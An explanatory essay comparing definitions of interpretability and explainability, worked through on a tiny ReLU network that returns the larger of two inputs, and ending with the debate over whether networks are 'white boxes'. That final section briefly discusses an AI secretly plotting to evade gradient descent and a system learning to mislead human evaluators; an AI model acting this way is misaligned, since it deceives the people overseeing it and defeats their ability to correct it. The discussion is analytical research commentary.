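# Interpretability and explainability of neural networks when the observer is another AI

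## Weights, activations and the several meanings of the two words

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications, additions and a few simple fixed functions. A training process sets most of the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs suit the task. The network's makers then usually have a system that works, but they cannot tell why it gives the outputs it does. Interpretability and explainability are the two usual names for the attempt to find out. For most of the history of this work, the explanations were meant for humans. Researchers now also use language models to explain other models, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) reviews this work at length. This raises the questions of whether the two names mean the same thing and whether either still has a definite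 meaning when the observer is itself an AI.

A network small enough to work through on paper has two inputs, a and b. Between the inputs and the output sit three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, each of which computes one intermediate number. All three apply a function called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The whole network is this:

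```
h1 = ReLU(a − b)
h2 = ReLU(b)
h3 = ReLU(−b)
output = h1 + h2 − h3
```

A network's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Here h1 multiplies a by 1 and b by −1, h2 multiplies a by 0 and b by 1, h3 multiplies a by 0 and b by −1, and the output unit multiplies the values of h1, h2 and h3 by 1, 1 and −1. These nine weights stay the same whatever the input, and they are few enough for a person to have picked by hand.

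Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and they change with the input. For (5, 2), a − b is 3, so h1 = 3, h2 = 2 and h3 = 0, and the output is 3 + 2 − 0 = 5. For (2, 5), a − b is −3, so h1 = 0, h2 = 5 and h3 = 0, and the output is 5. For (−1, −4), a − b is 3, so h1 = 3. Because b is negative, h2 = 0 and h3 = 4, and the output is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1.

We can prove from the weights, though not from three examples, that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. The difference h2 − h3 always equals b, because h2 equals b when b is positive, h3 equals −b when b is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The unit h1 equals a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. The output is h1 plus b, so it equals a when a is larger and b otherwise.

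*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) relates weights and activations to an older distinction between dispositional and occurrent mental states. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. This belief is dispositional, and its counterpart in a neural network would be in the weights. A judgement someone is making right now is occurrent, and its counterpart would be in the activations. Chalmers grants that it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs at all, but the comparison is useful without settling that. The nine weights give the network a standing ability to return the larger number, while the value h1 = 3 exists only when the network processes (5, 2).

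A network's internals are its weights and activations. The observer is the person or AI system that tries to understand a network, and the target model ("subject model" in some papers) is that network.

An explanation is an object, such as a sentence, a rule, a diagram or a simpler model, that somebody produces to make a network's behaviour understood. "It returns the larger number" is an explanation of the small network. "It returns a" is a worse one, since it gives the right output for (5, 2) and (−1, −4) but the wrong one for (2, 5). Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the network's outputs. A third explanation, "it checks which number is larger and passes that one on", has perfect fidelity because it agrees with the network on every pair. An explanation is faithful when it also matches how the network arrives at its outputs. The third explanation is not faithful, because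 the network adds to b any amount by which a exceeds b, and no part of it selects one input and passes it on.

### Who means what

The words "interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled usage. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* made the same complaint years earlier.

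Many researchers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish them but say they will use the terms loosely and interchangeably, as is common in the literature. Roughly, they say that people can see how an interpretable model makes its predictions from the way it is built, while an explainable model comes with explicit descriptions of what informs its decisions, such as logical rules or answers to questions.

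Other writers distinguish the two terms by timing. Some models are simple enough to understand as they stand. In a linear model, y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + …, the sign and size of each coefficient k show the direction and strength of an input's effect on the result. A short decision tree is also easy to inspect. Deep networks are not, so people explain them after training, which is called post hoc explanation. In this usage, interpretability is a property that a model has or lacks, and explainability is the substitute when a model lacks it. Simple models tend to do worse on complex tasks, according to Mumuni and Mumuni, and a post hoc explanation may not reflect the actual reasons for a prediction.

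The line between transparent and opaque models is less clear than it sounds. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that the coefficients of a linear model stop being informative when its inputs depend on one another. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, then y = 3x₁ and y = 3x₂ give the same outputs, and a reader who takes the coefficients at face value will credit one input or the other for no good reason. The small network belongs to the family that people call opaque, yet a patient reader can understand it in a few minutes. Size seems to matter more here than the type of model.

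Chalmers instead distinguishes the two words by audience. He defines interpreting an AI system as explaining what it is doing in terms a human can understand, so interpretability is itself a kind of explanation. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, especially end users and others affected by a system's decisions, and it is typically nontechnical. His example is telling a doctor or a patient why the patient received a certain diagnosis. Interpretability in the narrow sense is explanation for theorists, such as an account of how a language model encodes a model of the world, and it is often quite technical. If a researcher takes a large trained network apart and diagrams its mechanism, the work counts as interpretability in Chalmers's usage, but anyone who reserves that word for simple models would have to call the diagram a post hoc explanation.

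The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly swaps the two words. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, uses explainability for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability for the meaning of its output given what the system was designed to do. Explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why", along with what the decision means to the user. Suppose an auction house used the small network to find the winning bid. "It added 3 to 2" would fall under explainability, and "5 is the higher offer, so this bidder wins" under interpretability. Chalmers places mechanisms at the centre of the interpretability he cares about, whereas NIST places them under explainability. The contrast is weaker in practice, because NIST recommends much the same remedy for a lack of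 either. People should be given a description of how the system functions if explainability is lacking, and of why it made a particular prediction if interpretability is. NIST is revising the framework.

ISO/IEC makes explainability the umbrella term instead of separating it from interpretability, partly so that organisations can comply with regulations that use either word. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. In a note, it adds that explainability methods include ways of enabling interpretations as well as producing explanations.

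The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March, six months before publication, gives more detailed definitions. An explanation is the result of expressing a reason so that humans can understand it. An interpretation is the result of a human understanding such a reason, which can happen through direct observation, without an explanation. The draft also divides reasons into rationales and justifications. A rationale identifies something that affected the decision process, while a justification need only be enough to single out the decision, whether or not the system used it. For an output of 5, "5 is larger than 2" is a justification and "h1 contributed 3 and h2 contributed 2" is a rationale. The difference between a justification and a rationale is close to that between a high-fidelity explanation and a faithful one.

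| Usage | Interpretability | Explainability | Who does the understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, as in Mumuni and Mumuni | Same as explainability | Same as interpretability | Developers, regulators, managers, end users |
| Built in or added | Property of a model simple enough to follow as it stands | An account of the model, added after training | The same groups of people |
| Chalmers | Explanation for theorists, often technical | Explanation for end users and others affected, typically nontechnical | Humans, expert or not |
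| NIST | Meaning of the output, given the system's purpose | Representation of the mechanisms | Operators, overseers and users |
| ISO/IEC | Comes under explainability | Property that lets an audience comprehend the reasons for behaviour | "A given human audience" |

### When the observer is not human

Every entry in the right-hand column involves people. Chalmers and ISO/IEC include the human in the definition itself. The two NIST definitions do not, but the text around them refers to fitting descriptions to a user's role, knowledge and skill. A separate NIST report models the exchange as one between a machine learning model and human cognition. The model's output, such as a forecast of how much rain to expect at a beach, reaches a person as a stimulus, and the person encodes it as several mental representations.

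Requiring that a human understand is reasonable for these bodies' purposes. ISO/IEC starts from decisions that affect people's lives, and a patient who wants to know the reasons for a diagnosis gains nothing if another program understands them. But definitions written for that purpose give no guidance on whether to replace "human" with "observer" when the observer is an AI. Suppose a language model receives the nine weights and can then state the correct output for any pair, without running the network or ever explaining how it works. Under the wording of the ISO/IEC draft, no interpretation has taken place, because no human has understood anything. With "observer" in place of "human", one probably has.

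Exceptions include Ciatto and colleagues, who define the words relative to an agent, and Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), whose *Machine Reasoning Explainability* explicitly states that the recipient of an explanation may be an AI. Čyras and colleagues expect cases in which one AI agent asks another to justify an intended action, so that the two can reach or negotiate a common goal. Their running example is a 5G network managed by several software agents. One agent predicts that the delay on a connection will soon pass its limit of 25 milliseconds, and another has to find the cause, perhaps a congested router port. Knowing which inputs contributed most to the prediction can help locate that cause, and the explanation seems useful even if no technician reads it. Čyras and colleagues treat the purpose of an explanation as more important than the nature of its recipient.

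One drawback of defining the words relative to an observer is that "intelligible" no longer has a fixed standard. The ISO/IEC draft notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a decision process. That is plainly true for people, but one would have to test whether it is true for a given machine. From here on, except where a source uses the words differently, interpretability means how readily a given observer can assign correct meaning to a network's internals, and explainability means whether anyone can produce an explanation for a given audience.

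### Access, reading, explanation, understanding

Much of the confusion over the two words comes from running together four things that can occur separately.

White-box access is the ability to inspect, and usually to change, all of a network's internals. An observer can have this access without understanding what it finds. The term "black box" blurs the difference between access and understanding, and ISO/IEC sensibly splits it into two terms. A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only outputs, while an opaque box is one that lacks intrinsic interpretability, regardless of who holds its weights. If the makers of a large network publish all its weights, it is no longer closed, but it remains just as opaque for a human reader.

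Reading is working out what the numbers mean. Someone who has the weights 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 1, 1, −1 and knows where each one goes can compute the output for any pair of inputs, but may never notice that it is always the larger of the two. They are reading when they notice that h2 − h3 equals b and that h1 measures how far a exceeds b. They can do this without saying anything, as the note about direct observation in the ISO/IEC draft allows.

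Explaining a network is a separate step from reading its internals, and does not always start there. A tester with no access to the weights could feed the network a thousand pairs of numbers, see it return the larger one every time, and write down the correct rule. Chalmers calls this behavioural interpretability, as opposed to mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside the network. The tester's rule has perfect fidelity on the pairs tested, but the tester cannot know whether it will hold for the next pair, and the rule does not describe h1, h2 and h3.

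Understanding is a state of the recipient. "The output is max(a, b)" accurately and completely describes the network's behaviour, but it is useless to someone who has never met the notation. A rough test is to give the recipient a pair that the explanation did not mention, such as (−3, 1), and ask for the output. A recipient who can repeat the sentence but cannot work out that the output is 1 has not understood the explanation.

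## Three accounts of how interpreting and explaining relate

Several authors disagree about how interpreting, explaining and understanding are related and in what order they come. Some hold that explaining something makes it easier to interpret, others that interpreting it makes an explanation easier to understand. A more recent view is that a trained network already contains its explanation, which the interpreter must extract.

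### Explaining as a gain in interpretability

*An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability relative to an agent A, which may be "either human or software". A interprets an object X by assigning a subjective meaning to it, and X is interpretable for A if this takes little computational or cognitive effort. The function I_A(X) gives the degree of interpretability as a value between 0 and 1. It depends on A because the same object can score high for one agent and low for another. The longer version of the paper, *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues), gives road signs as an example of a highly interpretable object, since they carry symbols instead of text and drivers can take them in quickly.

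To explain X, on this account, is to produce a second object X′ that is more interpretable:

```
E(X) = X′   where   I_A(X′) > I_A(X)   for some agent A
```

When X is an AI model, Ciatto and colleagues grade explanations by two further conditions. Let M be the original model, M′ the model offered as its explanation, and Z the inputs of interest. A model can have more than one representation, so let R be the representation of M that A starts with and R′ a representation of M′.

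```
δ-admissible:    Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ
ε-clear for A:   I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε
```

Δf measures how much the two models' performance on Z differs. An admissible explanation therefore has high fidelity, and a clear explanation is much easier for A to interpret than what A had before.

In this example, M is the small network that returns the larger of its two inputs, and R is the table of its nine weights. M′ is the rule "return the larger", and R′ is the sentence that states it. The rule agrees with the network on every pair of inputs, so Δf is zero and the rule is admissible for any positive δ. A person and an AI both receive the table and then the rule, ε is 0.3, and the scores are invented.

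| Observer | Weight table | Rule | Gain | Clear at ε = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| AI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |

The same explanation, with the same perfect fidelity, is clear for the person but not for the AI. The AI has no difficulty with the rule, but it had almost none with the table either, so there was little room for a gain. No explanation of this network could be clear for this AI, because a gain of more than 0.3 would take its score above 1. The same is true of any agent that scores the original at 0.7 or higher. An explanation can therefore fail the clarity condition either because it is bad or because a capable recipient did not need it.

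Whether an explanation is admissible also depends on Z. Even "it returns a" is admissible if Z contains only pairs in which a is larger. Similarly, many methods for explaining a single prediction fit a simple model that only has to be right near one input.

An agent can also make a model easier to interpret without building a new model M′. Rewriting the table as "output = b + ReLU(a − b)", or plotting the output as a surface over a and b, changes only the model's representation. Ciatto and colleagues count this as interpretation alone. Extracting a decision tree from a network involves both interpretation and explanation, since the tree is a new model and has a form of representation that the network did not have.

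Whether an explanation is clear depends on the size of the gap between two scores, but Ciatto and colleagues intend the scores only to order objects by interpretability for a given agent. They say that the absolute values are of no interest and that nobody needs to be able to measure them. Suppose the person's scores for the table and the rule were 0.70 and 0.90, and the AI's were 0.50 and 0.95. Both would still rank the rule above the table, but the rule would now be clear for the AI, with a gain of 0.45, and unclear for the person, with a gain of 0.20. In the longer version, Ciatto and colleagues even need absolute values, because they define designing a transparent model as finding one whose representation scores above 1 − δ. Either the scores have a real scale, and somebody has to say how to measure it, or ε must be dropped and "clear" can only mean "more interpretable than before".

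Their claim that interpretation is subjective and explanation objective is also shaky. They argue that producing a high-fidelity model is a computation that does not depend on anyone's state of mind, but in the short version X′ is an explanation only if an agent gains from it. Reading "for some agent A" as requiring only that such an agent exists would make the condition objective, but it would also make explanations too easy to come by, since for almost any X′ one can imagine an agent that happens to find it easier than X. The longer version is more careful. There, an explanation only "possibly" brings a gain, and they grant that its effectiveness is subjective. It seems best to keep the two conditions separate, because anyone can check admissibility by running both models, while judging clarity always requires naming an agent.

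The formula also uses the same letter for the agent that explains and the agent that gains. In the longer version, Ciatto and colleagues call them the "explanator" and the "explanee". Either may be a person, a program or a mixed group, and they explicitly include exchanges in which no human takes part. The explanator offers a new representation or a new model, and the explanee reports whether it helped and can ask for finer detail. The exchange fails if the explanee still does not understand the explanator's most detailed account. The protocol is a sketch that nobody had yet built, but it rightly judges an explanation by whether it helped the recipient.

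Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, look at who the recipients are. They sort the agents around a machine learning system into six roles:

- creators, who build or own the system
- operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs
- executors, who make decisions informed by those outputs
- decision-subjects, whom the decisions affect
- data-subjects, whose personal data went into training
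- examiners, who audit or investigate the system

One agent can hold several roles. In Tomsett and colleagues' example of a website that auctions its advertising space, the website is both operator and executor. They expect people to fill most roles for now and machines to fill more of them over time.

An agent's role affects what it wants from an explanation. A loan applicant may want to know how to lower their risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who know this will game the system. Ciatto and colleagues attribute differences in interpretability to an agent's state of mind and background knowledge, but its role can also make a difference. Two copies of the same AI, one auditing a model and the other acting on its outputs, could reasonably rate the same explanation differently because they need answers to different questions.

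Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, suggests a way to provide the missing scale. Weller uses "machine interpretability" to mean both machines understanding people, as when a self-driving car at a crossroads has to respond to a driver who is beckoning it forward, and machines understanding each other. For the second, Weller proposes to measure an explanation by how much agent B's performance on a task improves after B receives limited information from agent A. This avoids having to quantify B's inner understanding. Weller thinks the measure might work for people too, for example by testing whether a chess beginner plays better after hearing "try to control the center".

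Such a measure could replace the invented scores with real ones. Suppose an observer's score is the share of new pairs for which it gives the right output within a fixed time. A gain of 0.70 then means 70 more correct answers per hundred, and a threshold of 0.3 makes sense. The limit on information matters because without it A could give B a copy of the network, and B would get everything right by running it. The choice of task matters just as much. "Return the larger" helps B a lot in predicting outputs, but it doesn't help B at all in predicting the effect of changing one of the weights.

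Weller suspects it may be easier to begin with communication between machines than between machines and people. A narrow communication channel might push machines to form general concepts that they can pass on efficiently. Weller would like people to understand these concepts but warns that some may be too complex to follow easily.

### Interpreting as work on an explanation

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) start from the philosophy of science, where an explanation has three parts: the thing to explain, the facts that explain it, and a process that connects the two. They argue that four standard models of explanation all apply to neural networks as they do to anything else scientists study.

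The oldest of these is the deductive-nomological model, in which one explains an event by deducing it from premises that include at least one law or law-like statement. For the small network, the weights, the ReLU function and the connections between units can serve as the law-like premises and the pair (5, 2) as the observation. The output 5 then follows by arithmetic. Erasmus and colleagues do the same for an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The premises are every weight and connection, the numbers that encode a particular image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and the classification follows from them. The other models yield other kinds of explanation. A statistical one, for instance, would explain the network's accuracy by citing how its makers trained it and on which images.

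Erasmus and colleagues hold that the list of weights is an explanation, even though few people would get anything out of it. Their indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to an explanation "does not entail" that the phenomenon is any less explainable. A deduction from millions of premises is harder to follow than one from ten, but it is still a deduction, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Complexity can damage understanding, which depends partly on the person trying to understand. They therefore see the familiar trade-off between a network's accuracy and its explainability as a trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

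The thesis is most convincing for deductive explanation, which is also the kind that a trained network with fixed weights requires. It is less convincing for statistical explanation. Erasmus and colleagues say that a mutated gene can explain a patient's cancer because it makes cancer more likely, and could not if it made cancer less likely. They also say that further facts may lower the probability of an event without making it less explainable. But by the first standard, an explanation should fail once enough such facts are added.

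Erasmus and colleagues use "explainable" in an unusual sense. Their definition does not involve an audience, and it applies to every neural network, including any that nobody will ever understand. People who call for explainable AI would then be calling for something that already exists. Erasmus and colleagues accept this and say that people should ask for interpretability instead.

Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way is to narrow what it covers. If a network has learned to return the absolute value of its input, the full explanation uses the function |x|, but someone who only cares about positive inputs can replace it with x. Another way is to use an approximation, for example by training a decision tree to imitate a network. They note that a tree that imitates a useful network closely tends to be very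 large, and that shrinking it makes it less accurate.

Interpretation can also keep everything and change only the form. A person can understand an English sentence but not its exact translation into another language, and in the same way, it can help to restate a network as an equivalent object that the recipient finds familiar. Trees and simple linear formulas are the usual choice because many people find them easy, but the definition does not require the more familiar version to be shorter or closer to ordinary language. For an observer that finds a table of weights more natural than a sentence, interpretation could mean turning the sentence into a table.

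All this is very close to what Ciatto and colleagues call explaining. In both accounts, an agent starts with something hard to understand and produces something easier. The main difference is that Erasmus and colleagues require the agent to start with an explanation, while Ciatto and colleagues allow any object, such as the network itself. Tomsett and colleagues instead reserve "explanation" for what a system provides about the cause of its output, "transparency" for information about its internals and training data, and "interpretation" for the understanding an agent gains from an explanation.

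| What happens | Ciatto and colleagues | Erasmus and colleagues | Tomsett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lists the weights and derives the output 5 | Representing the model | Explaining | Transparency |
| Someone replaces the list with "it returned the larger number" | Explaining | Interpreting | Explaining |
| The recipient grasps what the sentence means | Interpreting | Understanding | Interpreting |

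Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. The rest is about whether the list of weights should count as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues face an objection here from pragmatic theories of explanation, which hold that an explanation has to suit its audience and succeeds only if it produces understanding. On this view, a patient who asks why the classifier called her tissue dense and receives a printout of its weights has received no explanation.

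Erasmus and colleagues give three replies. First, there are many kinds of explanation, and a speaker can choose one that suits the occasion, so the definition of explanation need not mention the audience. Second, pragmatists accept the same three-part structure and add to it, so they could also adopt this account of interpretation, though their version would be more complicated. Third, and most important to Erasmus and colleagues, keeping explanation and understanding separate shows that complexity harms only understanding. They add that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that a person can have an explanation without understanding it. A student, for example, can repeat a correct explanation well before grasping it.

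The student is a good example, but the reply does not refute the pragmatist. "Understanding requires an explanation" does not imply "an explanation requires understanding", but the pragmatist has separate grounds for the second claim, such as the patient with the printout. The reply does show that the separation is useful, especially when observers differ as much as people and AI systems do. If what counts as an explanation depended on the audience, the same printout would be an explanation for one reader and not for another. It seems simpler to say that both readers have the same explanation and only one of them can use it.

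### Explanations already in the network

Some philosophers hold that explanations are parts of the world rather than texts about it, so a network is explainable simply because it exists. Erasmus and colleagues don't want to base their conclusion on this view, because people who call for explainable AI are not asking for that kind of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a position close to the philosophers' view and argue that researchers who look inside networks should seek exactly such explanations.

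Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with the fact that trained networks generalise. A network that does well on inputs it has never met must have picked up regularities from its training data, and regularities make compression possible. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position doesn't need to store its position at each moment. Similarly, training gives a network internal structure that is more compact than a list of right answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of this learned structure an "ur-explanation". They accept that some ur-explanations will be dull, because networks also memorise answers and rely on faulty rules of thumb.

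This gives an explanation something to be right or wrong about besides the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is fidelity under another name, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has the latter to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at every layer:

```
sᵢ ≈ xᵢ   at each layer i, for inputs drawn from D
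```

Here sᵢ are the values that follow from the explanation, xᵢ are the network's actual activations, and D is the range of inputs. For the pair (5, 2), the explanation "it adds to b any amount by which a exceeds b" predicts a 3 somewhere inside the network, and h1 is 3. The unfaithful alternative, "it checks which number is larger and passes that one on", predicts a selection step that the network does not have. Both explanations are δ-admissible for Ciatto and colleagues, who compare only inputs and outputs.

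Matching the activations is not enough for a good explanation. A complete record of the computation on one input matches them perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has such a record for every input. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a proof that the network gives that output. Erasmus and colleagues offer more or less the same deduction for the mammogram classifier. Both groups consider it an explanation, but not a very illuminating one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation that is also compact and uses the concepts the network learned.

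They decide whether an activation represents a concept using three tests from Jacqueline Harding's work on language models. The small network was never trained, but it can show how the tests apply to, for example, the proposal that h1 represents how far a exceeds b.

1. *Information.* The activation has to correlate with the property. It does: h1 is 3 for (5, 2) and 0 for (2, 5).
2. *Use.* The network has to rely on it. If we set h1 to zero for (5, 2), the output drops from 5 to 2, which is wrong.
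3. *Misrepresentation.* It has to be possible to make the network get the property wrong. If we copy the value h1 = 3 from the first pair into the computation for (2, 5), the output is 3 + 5 = 8. That would be the right answer for (8, 5), so the network now behaves as if a exceeded b by 3.

The proposal passes all three. But suppose the network is used to pick the winner of an auction. One analyst says h1 is the margin by which the first bidder wins. Another says it is a correction to a default answer of b. Both predict the same activations for every pair and the same results for every intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a network's ur-explanation is unique, and they could say the two analysts have found one explanation and put it in different words. But then correct predictions of activations and interventions would establish less about what h1 means than one might have hoped.

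Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their argument that there is anything to find from the debate over scientific realism. Realists say that the accurate new predictions of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. First, networks predict well on new data, so their representations probably correspond to real features of the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations behave as representations should under intervention, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. This is a decent reason to think that successful networks contain structure worth looking for, but a weaker reason to think that only one account of it is correct.

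The observer matters again when someone has to put the ur-explanation into a usable form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee of safe behaviour needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer the network roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. So although the network determines the ur-explanation, whether a particular explanation is good enough depends on the reader.

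Some readers may be unable to understand a network's concepts, however well they are explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a machine can understand from those a human can. Good explanations or translations can make some of the machine's extra concepts intelligible to people. They call the rest alien concepts. If alien concepts matter much to a network's behaviour, people cannot interpret it. They call the hope that these concepts do not matter much the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They regard this principle as a precondition for the whole field, but say that they offer no argument for it.

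The principle and the definition of an alien concept both refer to people. If the observer is another AI, that system's own concepts replace C_H, and different concepts will be untranslatable. There could be far fewer of them if capable networks tend to arrive at the same concepts, as some researchers suspect. But a network with an unusual training history might be alien to other networks as well as to people.

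### One without the other

A model can be interpretable without anyone having explained it. Ciatto and colleagues describe "transparent box design", which means building a model from data that a given agent will find highly interpretable from the start. Suppose a lender trains a decision tree with three questions, about income, existing debt and missed payments. A clerk can read the tree and work out its decision for any applicant, and so can a program. The tree isn't explaining a more complex model, and the clerk needs no simpler account of it. Erasmus and colleagues would answer that the tree, together with the applicant's details, is itself an explanation of the decision. The example therefore shows interpretability without explanation only if an explanation is a further object that somebody produces to make the model understood.

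People often explain networks whose internals nobody can read. Ciatto and colleagues distinguish strategies that use a model's internals from "pedagogical" ones, which use only its inputs and outputs. Suppose a hospital runs the mammogram classifier on several thousand images, records the results, and trains a small decision tree to reproduce them from a few measurements, such as how much of each image is white. A radiologist can use the tree to predict which images the classifier will call dense, even if nobody knows what any of the 18 layers does. But the hospital has had to build a second model to make this possible, and only that model is interpretable.

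The tree has the usual weakness of a rule inferred from outputs alone. If the classifier is responding to something that correlates with whiteness in this hospital's images, such as the settings of its X-ray machine, the tree could fail when the hospital replaces the machine.

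## What full access to the weights gives and what it leaves unknown

If the hospital had the classifier's weights, it could record every activation while the network processed an image, or change a weight and see whether the classification changed. Researchers disagree about how useful this access is. Some call neural networks "white boxes" because of it, and others find the phrase badly misleading.

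### The dispute over white boxes

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues against a moratorium on AI research partly by comparing neural networks with human brains. EEG and fMRI pick up only coarse traces of a brain's activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons, so parents and teachers have to shape children indirectly, through example, reward and punishment. Belrose writes that a network's developers, by contrast, have "full read-write access" to its internals. "Read" here only means fetching a stored number. She adds that developers can analyse and manipulate the network however they want at essentially no cost.

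For Belrose, the main benefit of full access to the weights is that developers can use gradient descent. They choose a score for the network's performance, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the score. The developers then adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeat the process.

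The small network from earlier shows how this works. Suppose someone wants its output for (5, 2) to be 6 instead of 5 and, to keep things simple, changes only the three outgoing weights, which are 1, 1 and −1. For this pair h1 = 3, h2 = 2 and h3 = 0, so increasing the first weight raises the output most and changing the third does nothing. A step that adds 0.05 times the activation to each weight gives:

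```
1.15 × 3 + 1.10 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 5.65
```

Further steps would bring the output arbitrarily close to 6. The person doing this doesn't need to know that the network returns the larger number. But the step already taken also unintentionally changed the output for (2, 5) from 5 to 5.5.

Belrose also claims that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. If an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, she argues, the plan would be part of what gradient descent computes over, and training would almost surely make it less likely, because gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well and a secret plot doesn't improve performance. Quintin Pope and Belrose later expanded the argument in the essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their further point that developers can reset an AI's memories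 after each experiment, which makes the experiment perfectly reproducible in a way that psychologists can't achieve with people.

The claim about trickery is too strong. A gradient reflects only how the weights affect the chosen score on the training inputs. Suppose a copy of the small network wrongly has 1 instead of −1 as the outgoing weight of h3. If b is positive in every training pair, h3 is always zero, so the gradient for each of its weights is also zero and training doesn't correct the fault. The copy then returns 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 for (−1, −4), when the right answer is −1. Adding a preference for simplicity, by shrinking any weight that does nothing for the score, would bring the faulty weight to 0 and the output to 3, which is still wrong. This fault isn't deliberate trickery, and more varied training pairs would expose it, but the same limit applies to anything a network does only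 on inputs unlike those in its training.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Sam Marks agrees that white-box access is a real advantage and that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a network to retain machinery that does not help its score. But he worries that if human evaluators reward outputs that look good to them, the gradient may push the system toward becoming good at misleading them.

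Byrnes wants everyone to stop using "black box" and "white box", and thinks both sides should accept two facts. Anybody who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on it, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. But if the model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it did not output "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, an aircraft's designers could probably explain fairly quickly why it pitches to one side in thin air, and the programmers who maintain an operating system can often explain its behaviour in minutes. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, doubits that explaining the model's output would take decades. He expects a fairly rigorous theory for such questions in less than ten years, provided that developers don't keep switching to architectures that work in entirely different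 ways.

People who object to "white box" also compare a trained network to a huge compiled program. Compiling turns human-readable code into instructions for a processor and discards the names and comments that showed what each part was for. Given a terabyte of such instructions, most engineers could inspect every bit, run the program one step at a time, and still say they had no idea how it worked. A network with a trillion weights seems no easier to understand, and may be harder, because no readable version of it ever existed.

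The best reply is that a network, unlike a compiled program, is differentiable. A small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the output, so gradient descent can find a useful change without anyone knowing what the weight does. Flipping one bit of a compiled program may have no effect or may crash it, and no gradient shows which bit to flip next. An engineer who wants to change the program's behavior has to understand at least some of how it works.

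This is a good argument that networks are easy to change, but not that they are easy to understand. A sound engineer with a thousand unlabelled sliders could nudge each one, measure the result and eventually get the sound she wanted without learning how the equipment produces it. Conversely, someone looking at a clock in a sealed glass case can see how the gears turn the hands but can't adjust them.

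Much of the dispute can be resolved by distinguishing four abilities: inspecting a network's internals, running it on chosen inputs, modifying its weights, and understanding what the weights do. A person with a printout of a large network's weights can inspect it but has no practical way to run it. An AI company's customers can usually run its models but not inspect them, and some companies let customers modify a model through further training without showing them the weights.

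Replying to Byrnes, Belrose says her arguments hold "as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization", as opposed to rewards and punishments or carefully worded prompts. Her case therefore depends on developers' ability to modify the network, and it is strong on that point. The earlier remark that developers can analyse a network at essentially no cost is much harder to defend, unless "analyse" only means computing things about the network.

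### Different weights, same function

The weights are hard to understand partly because many different sets of them can produce the same function. The hidden units of the small network have no natural order, because the output unit adds up their contributions and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Listing h3 first, then h1, then h2 therefore leaves the function unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. Three units have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, which give six different lists of nine weights for the same function, and sixteen units have about 21 trillion possible orders.

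The scale of each unit is arbitrary too, because ReLU(cx) = c × ReLU(x) for any positive number c. If we double both incoming weights of h1 and halve its outgoing one, h1 becomes 6 instead of 3 for (5, 2), but it still contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the output. Any other positive factor also works, so there are infinitely many equivalent lists. Negative factors don't work because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently.

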